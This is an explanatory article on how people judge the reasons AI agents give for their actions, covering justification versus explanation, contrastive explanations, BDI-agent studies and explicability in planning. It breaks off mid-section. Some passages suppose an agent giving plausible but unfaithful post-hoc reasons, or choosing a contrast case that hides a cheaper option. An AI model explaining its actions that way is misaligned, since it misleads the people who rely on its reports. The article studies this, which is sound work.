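# How people judge the reasons AI agents give for their actions

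## What does it mean for an AI agent to justify an action?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a program that plans deliveries, or a language model that can browse shops and place orders. People who use such a system, or are affected by its actions, sometimes ask why it did what it did. They may get an explanation, which is an account of why the action happened. They may also get a justification, which defends the action by citing norms, values or results that support it. Whether people accept a justification is a separate question from whether they should, but the two are easy to confuse.

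Suppose an office manager tells an AI purchasing agent to buy the cheapest printer. The cheapest one on sale costs £120. The agent buys one for £160, and the manager asks why.

### Causes, reasons and excuses

Some true answers would give the manager only a cause. For example, a software fault might have made the agent stop at the first listing it found. That would explain the purchase but not count in its favour. A reason is a consideration that bears on what to do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three roles that reasons can play. A normative reason counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which someone acted. An explanatory reason makes sense of the action, whether or not it favoured the action or moved anyone. A finance minister may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax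 will reduce child obesity, but introduce it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened, so he has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is the supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is that he believes in it.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason a person acts on is also a cause of the action. His argument relies on cases where a person has more than one reason to act. Someone who hoovers early in the morning may know that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but may act on only one of these reasons. Similarly, the purchasing agent's records might contain both a repair forecast and a list of approved sellers. The agent could cite either to justify the purchase, but it is possible that neither affected it.

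The words "explanation" and "justification" have no settled meaning in writing about automated decisions. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) use "explanation" for a description of how a system reached a decision, and "justification" for reasons that aim to make the decision acceptable. Their running example is a lender's model that scores an applicant's likelihood of default from 0 to 1. One applicant has a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults. A common technique called SHAP splits the model's score into contributions from each fact. The baseline is 0.4, the low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3 and the stable job subtracts 0.1. The total of 0.8 is over the lender's threshold, so the lender refuses the loan. This breakdown shows the applicant which facts counted and by how much, but it doesn't show that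 a lender ought to hold a low income against anyone, or that the threshold is in the right place. European law has mostly focused on explanations. Tajouri and colleagues find no explicit duty to justify decisions in either the EU's data protection regulation or its AI Act, although the AI Act's language on accountability comes close.

A complete explanation can even count against a decision. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs. It weighs all the proper factors, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. Other explanations contain too little information to justify an action. For example, some agents learn by reinforcement, using trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In *Metanormative Theory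 for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) call "it maximized the reward" uninformative as a justification. A well-trained agent of this kind could give the same answer for almost anything it did.

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses in the 1950s. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a poisoned cake. A host who serves the cake without knowing about the poison has done the wrong thing but has an excuse, ignorance. If the host knew about the poison and the guests were about to kill the host's family, the host might claim that serving the cake was right, which is a justification. The purchasing agent would be offering an excuse if it reported that its price data were a day old and showed the more expensive printer at £110. An apology would admit the fault without an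 excuse, and the agent might also offer to return the printer. Justifications, excuses and apologies can all calm an annoyed manager, so a drop in annoyance does not by itself show that the manager now thinks the purchase was right.

### Three defences of one purchase

If the agent does claim that it was right to spend the extra £40, it could defend the purchase by pointing to its outcome, a stated rule or a norm. The manager would have different things to check in each case.

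The outcome defence is that the more expensive printer will need fewer repairs and so cost less over its life. To check this, the manager has to estimate from repair rates and repair bills whether the saving is likely to exceed £40. On the day of the purchase the manager has only a forecast, which the repair record may contradict two years later. The manager may also have meant "cheapest" as the lowest price today, perhaps because this month's budget is nearly gone. In that case, the agent did not do what the manager asked, even if its forecast is correct.

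A stated rule is a norm written down for the agent, which the agent can cite. Suppose the company's purchasing policy allows orders only from approved sellers, and the seller of the £120 printer is not approved. Repair rates no longer matter. The manager needs to confirm that the policy exists, covers this purchase and outranks a direct instruction, and that the seller is not on the approved list. This is usually quick, and the manager can do most of it without knowing anything about printers. These checks don't show whether the policy is sensible.

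For the norm defence, imagine that no policy mentions the cheap seller, but that the seller has a history of passing off returned goods as new. The agent's defence is that the manager would not want to deal with such a business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes a norm as a group's rule about what is "appropriate, allowed, required, or forbidden", and many norms exist only in people's attitudes and what they expect of one another. The manager must check the seller's history and then, which is harder, whether people in the office hold this norm strongly enough to pay £40 for it. The manager is a better judge than the agent of whether it is worth £40. If the manager does not care who sells the printer, the defence fails, even if the agent was right about the seller.

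All three defences could be sound at once. They could also all be sound while the real cause was the software fault.

### What people predict and what they think right

The norm defence depends on what the manager expects of the agent, and "expects" has two senses. A predictive expectation is what a person thinks the agent will do, and a normative expectation is what the person thinks it ought to do. If the agent has added a paid extended warranty to every order for a year, the manager can expect to find one on the printer order and still think it wrong that it is there. If the agent declined a discount meant for charities, the manager might be surprised but approve.

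Writers on AI sometimes blur this distinction. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) proposes that assistants should act in line with users' expectations, which it explains as choosing actions that avoid surprising the user. The warranty would pass that test. The work also proposes that assistants check in before doing something the user may not expect, but the warranty would not trigger a check-in, because this user expects it.

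People make the same distinction about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports that people often expect others to act selfishly even when they are ready to act altruistically themselves. For instance, people who give blood for free expect others to want money for it. The entry also describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's narrower use of "normative expectation" to mean a person's belief about what *other people* think ought to happen. In her terms, the person's own view of what ought to happen is a personal normative belief. The two can differ, so an experimenter has to decide which one to ask about.

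### Explainable, normative and justified agency

*Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) defines three abilities an AI system can have. It has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities when asked, and normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. It has justified agency if it "follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms". In Langley's example, a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital speeds, runs red lights and drives along a pavement, then explains that saving a life came before traffic law and politeness. Langley wants artificial agents to be able to defend breaking norms in the same way, by appealing to a more important one.

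The purchasing agent could have one of these abilities without the others. If its catalogue leaves out unapproved sellers, it follows the purchasing policy but has no such reason to report. Langley hypothesizes that any system with explainable and normative agency will also have justified agency, without extra mechanisms, because a designer can encode norms in much the same way as goals. Langley allows, however, that norms may need richer explanations than goals do.

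Langley also argues that an explanation must give genuine insight into why the agent acted, so a "plausible post hoc rationalization" does not count. Langley concludes that this rules out opaque policies learned from large training sets. The standard is hard to meet today, since a purchasing agent built on a large language model runs on such a policy.

Babic and colleagues think that a decision can be justified without insight into what motivated it. On their view, an explanation has to supply the motivating reason, which after-the-fact approximations of an opaque model cannot do, while a justification needs only good normative reasons. They compare this to an appeal court, which checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the judge made legal errors, but does not look for the judge's true motives. Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly prefer an understanding of why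 a decision is correct to openness about an algorithm's inner workings. Knoks and Slavkovik give grounds for doubting this view, because they class "justified" with "fitting" as a word for how an agent responds to its situation. For example, someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds correctly, but someone who makes the same donation because most doctors have brown eyes does not.

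Much of this disagreement goes away if one asks what the justification is for. The repair figures may show that the purchase was sound, whatever led to it. But if the manager wants to know whether to let the agent buy the office chairs next month, the sound purchase is poor evidence on its own, because a fault that happened to lead the agent to a good printer may lead it to a bad chair. Langley's requirement is therefore hard to give up for an agent that will keep acting.

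Research on people subject to automated decisions, such as jobseekers and benefit claimants, uses "justification" differently. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) define justifications as describing the norms and values that guide a system's deployment, with an emphasis on the institution's reasons for using it. They contrast this with the machine-learning sense, in which a program generates a defence of one particular output. The idea that institutions owe reasons to the people affected by their decisions is an old one in political philosophy, as *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) recounts.

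They want justifications to be normative (stating values), argumentative (including more than one point of view), challengeable (inviting opposition) and relational (suiting the relation between the institution and the person). Their worked example is a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability. One sample sheet sets out arguments on both sides of whether misclassification can harm people. In the printer case, this kind of justification would address the company's decision to let software do its buying and what the company wanted from it. That would be of some interest to a supplier who keeps losing orders, but it would not answer the manager's question about the £40.

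Kolářová and Schmude warn that justifications not grounded in explanations can satisfy readers while conveying nothing true about the system. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the action. A post-hoc explanation, one produced after the decision, can be highly plausible without being faithful at all.

### How researchers measure acceptability

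Acceptability is the degree to which a person considers a justification good enough. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they ask people to rate blame, trust, satisfaction or agreement, or they watch what people do.

These questions measure different things. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of agents whose software works from explicit beliefs and desires, participants rate statements such as "This explanation of how the autonomous system works is satisfying", and others about the explanation's detail, completeness and usefulness. A person could agree with all of these and still think that the system acted badly. Another item, on whether the system's actions are "very predictable", measures predictive expectations. Participants also say which of two explanations they prefer, and how strongly, but this doesn't show whether either is good enough.

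Blame is closer to a judgment of the action, and *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) uses it to study reactions to harm caused by AI. But a low blame rating for the agent may mean that people found its conduct acceptable, or that they hold its developer responsible. Researchers can also measure behaviour. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) tested whether their generated justifications helped people correctly decide if a prediction was accurate, and whether people were satisfied. Both measures improved. Satisfaction could have risen without better decisions, and a study that measured only satisfaction would not detect this.

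*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) measured norms with a method from economics that puts money at stake, in two experiments with 2,658 people in the UK and the US. In one experiment, participants considered eleven ways in which one player could split £10 with another who has no say. Some read that a person made the split, and others that the person had delegated it to a language model. Participants rated each split on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", which the researchers coded from −1 to 1. Asking about appropriateness matters because standard economic theory predicts that a purely self-interested player gives nothing, while the usual norm is an equal split. Participants earned an extra 50p if their rating of a randomly chosen split matched the most common one. The bonus gives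 people a motive to think about the norm with some care. It also means that the ratings record what people believe others find appropriate, since a participant with unusual private views does better by not reporting them.

Much of the evidence on AI agents comes from vignette studies, in which people judge a short written scenario. An experimenter could randomly assign half the readers to a printer story with the repair defence and half to an otherwise identical story with the purchasing policy. If the ratings differ, the defence caused the difference. Researchers can also use vignettes to study events that nobody could stage, such as fatal accidents.

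One weakness of using vignettes to study justification is that readers normally take the stated facts as given, such as that the printer needs fewer repairs or that the seller is not approved. A manager in a real office would have to check them, and might not trust the agent's figures. Vignettes can therefore show which considerations people count as good reasons once they believe them, but they show much less about whether people would believe an agent that offered those reasons, or about what happens when a language model words its own defence and the user argues back.

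Ratings may also be a poor guide to how people behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Richard LaPiere's 1934 report of a sharp gap between widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States and the tolerant behaviour he witnessed. It adds that, in studies of racial prejudice, normative beliefs were more likely to determine behaviour in long-lasting relationships than in the brief encounters typical of experiments. Someone who works with the same purchasing agent every day may be closer to a long-lasting relationship, while a participant who reads about a robot for two minutes is certainly in a brief encounter.

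## When do people ask an agent why, and what answer do they want?

The office manager asked about the printer because the agent hadn't bought the one the manager expected. If the £120 model had arrived, the manager would probably have asked nothing. People question one another for the same reason. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the example of a toddler who makes an optimal chess move, which confuses onlookers because it doesn't fit their idea of what toddlers can do. The need for explanations falls over time, and people also ask fewer questions of someone they trust.

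### Surprise and the demand for an explanation

Researchers in AI planning use the term "explicability" for a measure of how closely an agent's plan matches the one a person expects. When the two differ, people often want to know why. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that this mismatch is usually why non-expert users of household robots ask about a particular action, and that a good answer helps them find its source. Without an answer, some users become suspicious. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), a study of people solving problems with an AI helper, five participants stressed the need for explanations. One participant sometimes felt that the helper "would choose incorrect moves on purpose".

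Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) measured the link between surprise and the demand for explanations in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, beliefs are what the program has recorded about its surroundings, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it is carrying out. These terms name parts of the software and don't imply that it has a mind. In the paper's running example, a user asks a kitchen robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table where the cups are, but it goes to open the dishwasher first.

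Thirty-three volunteers from universities each read three to six short scenarios of this kind, rated their surprise from 1 to 5, and said whether they would like an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). On the study's reported coefficients, the chance of wanting an explanation was about 42% for someone not at all surprised and about 71% for someone one point higher. The chance therefore less than doubled, although Wang and colleagues describe people as more than three times as likely to want an explanation. The study did not vary surprise experimentally, so it shows only that surprise and wanting an explanation are correlated.

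The 42% figure also suggests that people ask for other reasons. Surprise comes from an action they didn't predict, but they may also ask "why?" because they think the agent should have acted differently, as the manager might about the extended warranty on the printer.

Wang and colleagues' own method for deciding when a robot should explain itself would miss this case. For each action, the program keeps a list of the actions a user expects next. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it. A purchasing agent that worked this way would explain the warranty once and then treat it as expected, even if the manager kept objecting.

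### The contrast case in a why-question

A surprised person usually has an alternative in mind. The psychologist Denis Hilton proposed in 1990 that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than", and that a good answer picks out what differs between the actual case and the alternative. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) uses the example of why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If the alternative is defeating Japan by conventional means, the answer is that the bomb saved the hundreds of thousands of lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign. The bombing would not have happened without the war between the two countries, but the war doesn't explain the difference because it is part of both cases. If the alternative is dropping the bomb on North Korea in 1951, the answer is that in 1945 the United States did not fear nuclear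 retaliation from Japan's allies.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and brought AI researchers the idea that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls the alternative the "foil", or contrast case. The survey's example is a program that identifies arthropods from pictures. In the example's simplified data, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has four wings and a stinger, and a fly has two wings and no stinger. If a user asks why the program labelled a picture as a bee rather than a fly, the program should mention the wings and the stinger. The legs become relevant only if the user had expected something like a spider, which has eight.

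To answer this way, an agent has to work out which alternative the person had in mind, find the causes of its action, and discard those that would also have applied to the alternative. It then has to choose from the remaining causes, because Miller finds that people rarely want a complete list and normally settle for one or two. In the printer case, the agent can leave out the manager's order and the office's need for a printer, because they apply to both models. If it rejected the £120 model because the seller was not approved, it can give that as the answer. But if the manager meant "rather than asking me first", the approved list doesn't answer the question, and the agent needs to say what authority it had to spend the extra £40.

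Miller also reports that people find statistical generalizations unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause accompanies them. Telling the manager that "most offices your size buy this model" would not explain why this office's agent bought it. The word "why" is ambiguous in another way, a point Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It can mean "how did this come about?", as when someone asks why planets are spherical, or "what is this for?", as when someone asks why ball bearings are spherical. Citing the software fault would answer the manager's question only in the first sense.

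The choice of contrast case can also make an action look better than it was. Hilton's answer about the bomb serves as a defence if the only alternative was the island campaign, but a much weaker one if the United States could have demonstrated the bomb over an uninhabited area. Similarly, the purchasing agent could truthfully explain why it bought the £160 printer rather than one for £250 without telling the manager about the £120 one.

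### Grice's maxims as tests of an answer

People usually give explanations in conversation, so Hilton argues that explanations should follow the rules of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975. *Explainable AI* (2017) summarizes Grice's four maxims as saying only what you believe (quality), only as much as is necessary (quantity), and only what is relevant (relation), and saying it "in a nice way" (manner). Hilton's word for manner is "clear", which is a more useful test.

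The purchasing agent would fail on quantity if it described all forty printers it had considered, and on relation if it praised the print speed when the manager had asked about the price. It would fail on manner if it replied with a supplier code, and on quality if it cited a repair forecast it didn't believe. The manager can spot excess, irrelevance and jargon just by reading the answer. An insincere reason can look convincing, so detecting one takes some knowledge of how the agent made its choice.

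*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends contrastive answers as a way to satisfy the maxims of quantity and relation. This makes sense, because the contrast case determines what is relevant and how much is enough. But contrastive answers don't help with quality, the maxim of truthfulness, since an agent can invent a difference between two printers as easily as any other reason.

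### What people want when an output is unexpected

In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people which explanation they would want from a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Some participants chose from a list and others answered in their own words. When the output matched their expectations, most participants wanted no explanation. Those who did want one mostly asked for a factual explanation, which identifies the features of the text that led to the category.

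When the output did not match their expectations, participants wanted a different kind of explanation, but those choosing from the list agreed less about which kind. Those who answered in free text slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings led to the output. Based on Hilton's model, one would expect participants to ask about the category they had thought correct. The same two researchers had examined the role of expectations in *That's (not) the output I expected!* (2021), and Riveiro now leads a project on it. The project's page, Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations*, reports that earlier studies found people want an explanation to address what they expected, not only the system's internal mechanisms.

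These findings may be compatible. If the program files someone's complaint as a compliment, that person may well think it is broken, and would want to know both what went wrong inside it and why it missed the right category. Still, the results changed with the format of the question, so neither format reliably shows what users would ask for unprompted.

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, controlled what people expected. They built a fictitious dating site, which 227 single people in the United States used. They told users that the site normally generated five "Top Picks", then showed them two, five or ten. They also offered a detailed explanation of the matching algorithm, a brief one or none. Detailed explanations increased trust and perceived understanding when the site produced more or fewer picks than usual,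 while brief ones worked better when it produced five.

*To explain or not?*, a Penn State news article about the experiment, gives a slightly different account, in which a simple explanation was enough for users who got ten picks and only those who got two needed more detail. Both accounts agree about the users who got two. The experiment is better evidence than Wang and colleagues' survey that broken expectations create a need for explanation, because the researchers decided at random who would be surprised. But each of the nine conditions had only about 25 people, which is not many for detecting how explanations and expectations interact.

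Users wanted an explanation even for a pleasant surprise. Sun suggests that people who get two or ten matches may think they have done something wrong, or that something is wrong with them. If so, they were partly asking about themselves, and a fuller account of the algorithm might have reassured them. The manager has no such worry about the printer and may be satisfied with a one-sentence explanation.

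### Are shorter answers better?

If a contrastive answer leaves out everything that the two cases share, it should be shorter than a full one, and people might be expected to prefer it. The evidence for this is mixed. Wang and colleagues had their participants rate six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The action alone | 1.53 |
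| The overall goal alone | 1.59 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| The key circumstances | 4.38 |

In the dishwasher example, the key circumstance is that the door was shut. Adding a redundant action to the circumstances lowered the rating a little, which supports leaving out unnecessary detail. But explanations that stated only the action or the goal were rated far lower than a long list of beliefs. A user who has just asked the robot to load the dishwasher already knows the goal and can see the action, so they learn nothing new from either explanation.

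Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found that answers can be too short. Their analysis of trust used data from 74 people, recruited through universities and social media. Participants imagined that a phone assistant had bought them a bus ticket home, although they usually walked or cycled. They ranked five explanations made up of beliefs, desires, "valuings" and links. A valuing says what makes one option better than another, and a link says how one action makes another possible.

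The most popular explanation combined beliefs and valuings: no bicycle was available, there was money for the fare, and the bus was quicker than walking, which SAM believed mattered most to the user. People preferred this to a longer version that added a desire and a link, and to shorter versions with only beliefs or only valuings. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for desires. Including a link cut the odds by 69%, but only the longest explanation had one, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

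Hilton's model may explain why the middle length did best. Someone who usually walks or cycles has two contrast cases. The missing bicycle explains why SAM didn't choose cycling, and the time saved explains why it didn't choose walking. Each of the shorter explanations covered only one of these. The survey didn't test this interpretation, and people may have liked the valuing because it appealed to the user's own priorities. Participants also rated whether each explanation was "acceptable", but the survey defined this as a valid explanation of the software's behaviour, so the ratings don't show that people approved of the purchase.

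In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff compared full and contrastive answers directly. His program represents an agent's goals as a tree, with branches for the different ways of reaching each goal. For example, an office agent can get coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, from a colleague's office if Ann is in, or from a shop if it has money. Suppose it picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

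- The agent had the goal of getting kitchen coffee.
- Its own card was available.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It ranked using its own card above using a colleague's.
- It ranked kitchen coffee above shop coffee.

If the user asks why it got its own card instead of a colleague's, the program removes everything from its answer that doesn't bear on that choice. This leaves two parts, that its own card was available and that it ranked that card higher. If the user doesn't name an alternative, the program combines the answers for every alternative it identifies, which makes the answer longer. In Winikoff's tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, full answers kept growing with the complexity of the choice, but the typical contrastive answer stopped growing once the full one had more than about ten parts. Researchers have also built contrastive explanations for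 rule-based systems and planners.

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online, and analysed 104 of the 161 responses after removing those that were careless or inconsistent. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones and the rest read none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both systems. The median difference was between a third and two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale. (The paper gives the full group's two medians in one order in one place and in the opposite order in another.)

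Preferences were less consistent when all participants compared the two kinds of explanation for each scenario at the end. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one of the scenarios where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation covered only why the robot used the spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants had not been thinking about tossing. If so, the full explanation was longer but included the reason they wanted, which the contrastive one lacked. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

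Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In the two scenarios where participants preferred the full explanation, people who read full explanations were less likely than people who read none to believe that the system had done what it should. People's preference for an explanation therefore does not reliably predict whether it will persuade them that the agent acted well.

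Winikoff speculates that the full explanations were too long or too complex, but the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they thought their explanations had the right level of detail. Alternatively, a longer explanation may give readers more claims to disagree with. If so, a fall in confidence could be useful when the agent has made a mistake, though the systems in this experiment were meant to be trustworthy. Some of the results favouring contrastive explanations are also fragile. For example, the difference in trust in the drone had a p-value of 0.042 in a study that tested nine hypotheses, several of them across six scenarios.

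A full answer may also help people judge what an agent is generally like, which Hilton separates from explaining one event. Suppose Paul helps Linda today, though he has hardly ever helped her before, and he helps almost everyone else he knows. Something about today explains why he helped her this time, but his record with other people shows that he is helpful. Similarly, a contrastive answer can tell the manager why the agent rejected the £120 printer, but deciding whether to let it buy the office chairs requires knowing how it chooses in general, which a single comparison between two printers won't show.

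In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), some participants rejected AI explanations that compared them with other people. They preferred a complete explanation of their own case, because "everyone has different personal context". Others liked some of the comparisons. An explanation's length matters less if people don't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that many participants in an online study of AI decision support spent little time on the explanations.

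### From prepared explanations to conversation

In the BDI studies, people read explanations that researchers had prepared and could not reply. Winikoff and Sidorenko suggest testing dialogues in which the agent gives one reason first and adds more as the user interacts with it. Miller imagines a conversation like this with a program that identifies arthropods. The user asks why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle, then how the program counted the legs, and finally why it didn't choose an octopus, which also has eight. Each question shows what the user still wants to know, so the program can give short answers without guessing.

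A purchasing agent built on a language model can already hold this kind of conversation. The manager can type "why not the £120 one?", which avoids the problem with the pancake explanation. But the agent may have nothing like Winikoff's tree, which sets out the alternatives and the conditions for choosing them before anyone asks. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) questions whether explanations remain reliable when an agent includes a language model, since developers train these models to predict the next piece of text.

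## Can the fit between an agent's behaviour and human expectations be measured?

Some agents, such as planning programs, have an explicit record of their alternatives. A planning program stores what each available action requires, what it changes and a numerical penalty for taking it. The program searches for the sequence of actions that reaches its goal with the lowest total penalty. Researchers can describe a person's beliefs about the agent in the same form, then calculate how far the agent's plan departs from the one the person expects. They can also calculate which facts the person would have to learn for the plan to make sense.

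### Two models of one agent

Suppose the printer has arrived, and a delivery robot has to carry it from the loading bay to the manager's office. The robot can go through a door or take a long corridor around the building. The manager thinks the door is open, but it is locked, and security staff would take nine minutes to unlock it. The journey times in minutes are:

| Route | Manager's model of the robot | Robot's own model |
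|---|---|---|
| Through the door | 4 | 13 |
| Long corridor | 10 | 10 |

The program plans with the agent's own model, called A in this example. The person's model of the agent, H, contains what the person believes about the agent's abilities, surroundings and goal. The best plan is to take the corridor according to A but the door according to H, so when the robot sets off down the corridor, the manager thinks it is wasting six minutes.

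Explicability is the match between the agent's plan and the one expected under the person's model, H. One way to measure it is to compare costs. Let C(π, H) be the cost of plan π under H, and C*(H) the lowest cost of any plan under H. The plan is explicable when C(π, H) ≈ C*(H). The corridor plan costs 10 under H, against a minimum of 4, so it is not very explicable. The door plan is perfectly explicable, even though it would really take 13 minutes.

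Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) distinguish explicability from predictability in *Explicability?*. A plan's predictability depends on how many ways it could continue once a person has seen it begin. If two open doors led to the office equally quickly, either route would be explicable, but the manager could not tell in advance which the robot would take.

### Learning an explicability score from ratings

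Cost is not the only possible measure. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, compared the contents of the plans, using three distances that run from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common):

- **Action distance** is one minus the share of actions that the two plans have in common, ignoring their order. The robot's plan is to load the printer, take the corridor and unload. The expected plan is to load, use the door and unload. They share two of four different actions, so the distance is 0.5.
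- **Causal-link distance** applies the same calculation to links between actions, where one action produces a condition that the next one needs.
- **State-sequence distance** compares the facts that hold after each step. It counts every extra step in the longer plan as a complete mismatch.

A car changing lanes shows why one distance isn't enough. Drivers expect it to indicate and then move across. If it moves across and then indicates, the action distance is 0 because the actions are the same, but the state-sequence distance is above 0 because the light is off while the car moves.

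To learn how much each kind of difference matters to people, Kulkarni and colleagues showed simulations of 40 car plans to 20 people with driving licences, who marked each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions that a driver marked as explicable. The researchers then trained a statistical model on 159 of these scores to predict a plan's score from its three distances. Its predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores for the car, and about 75% in a second task with a delivery robot.

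The planner uses the predicted score to guide its search. It compares each partial plan with the expected plan, predicts a score and extends the partial plan with the highest score. After finding a complete plan, it keeps searching within a cost limit and collects plans with better scores, because a score can rise or fall as a plan grows. For example, a car's score falls if it switches on its indicator only after turning into a parking space.

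Ten people then rated plans for 13 new driving problems, and on average scored the explicable plan higher than the most efficient one in all 13. In seven of the problems the explicable plan was less efficient, so a planner that considered only efficiency would not have chosen it. The delivery robot could save a journey by carrying a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, but the nine people who rated its plans gave higher scores when it made separate trips. These groups were small, but rating plans for new problems is a better test than measuring how well the statistical model fits its training data.

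### Correcting the person's model

The agent can change what the person believes instead of changing its plan. Model reconciliation explains a plan π by correcting the person's model H until π is the best plan in it. If E is a set of corrections and H + E is the corrected model, the agent looks for the smallest E for which C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E).

Suppose the manager wrongly believes that the door is unlocked, the lift is working and the robot has its old battery. The robot could correct all three beliefs, but the smallest sufficient explanation is "the door is locked". Once the manager knows this, the door route takes 13 minutes in the manager's model and the corridor takes 10, so the corridor is the best plan. Telling the manager only about the lift would leave the door route at four minutes and would not explain why the robot chose the corridor.

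This selects facts much as a contrastive explanation does, but the agent doesn't have to guess which alternative the person had in mind, because its plan is at least as good as every other under the corrected model. However, the corrections that explain a later journey can make an earlier one look like a mistake again, so an agent that works with someone for months may have to give more than the smallest explanation each time.

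### Acting as expected or explaining

The robot now has two options. It can use the door, as the manager expects, and arrive three minutes later than necessary, or it can take the corridor and explain. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats expected behaviour and explanation as complementary ways of reducing the same distance, the one between the agent's model and the user's expectations. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine them in one quantity for the planner to minimize:

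number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan

The extra cost is the plan's cost minus the lowest possible cost under the agent's own model. The designer chooses α, the weight of a unit of extra cost relative to one correction. The plan must also be the best one in the person's model after the corrections.

For the printer delivery, the door route needs no correction but wastes three minutes, so its total is 3α. The corridor needs one correction but wastes no time, so its total is 1. The totals are equal when α is one third, when one correction counts as much as three wasted minutes. If α is 0.1, the door's total is 0.3 and the robot waits for security. If α is 1, the door's total is 3 and the robot takes the corridor and explains. There seems little reason for α to be low in an office, where the manager can read one sentence in a few seconds. It might reasonably be much lower for a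 rescue robot with a poor radio link and a busy commander.

There can also be options in between. In one of the 2017 paper's examples, a robot in a damaged building has to photograph a location, and the commander expects it to use a passage that is now blocked. The robot could clear the rubble from another passage, which is slow but requires it to report only that the expected passage is blocked. Its most efficient route goes through two gaps that the collapse opened, which it would also have to report. Even the most explicable plan needs some explanation, because the expected one is impossible.

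The same paper reports average figures from a search-and-rescue experiment:

| Plan | Corrections needed | Cost to the robot | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 3 |
| Explicable | None | 16 | 10.5 |

The explicable plan, which matched expectations exactly, had almost three times the cost of the robot's lowest-cost plan. With these averages in the formula, the explicable plan has the lowest total when α is below about 0.13, the balanced plan when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the lowest-cost plan when α is above 0.5. The averages come from different sets of cases, so these thresholds only illustrate how the formula works.

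The formula counts the burden on the robot but not the effort a person needs to understand a correction or follow an odd plan. The search was also slow. On one test problem, a program took 19 seconds when the two models differed in two ways and about an hour and a half when they differed in ten.

### The search-and-rescue experiments

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people explain plans in this way and whether they understand such explanations. In the first experiment, students took the robot's role. Each saw an accurate map of a damaged building, a route, and a teammate's out-of-date map. They had to mark changes on the teammate's map that would show the route worked and was the best one.

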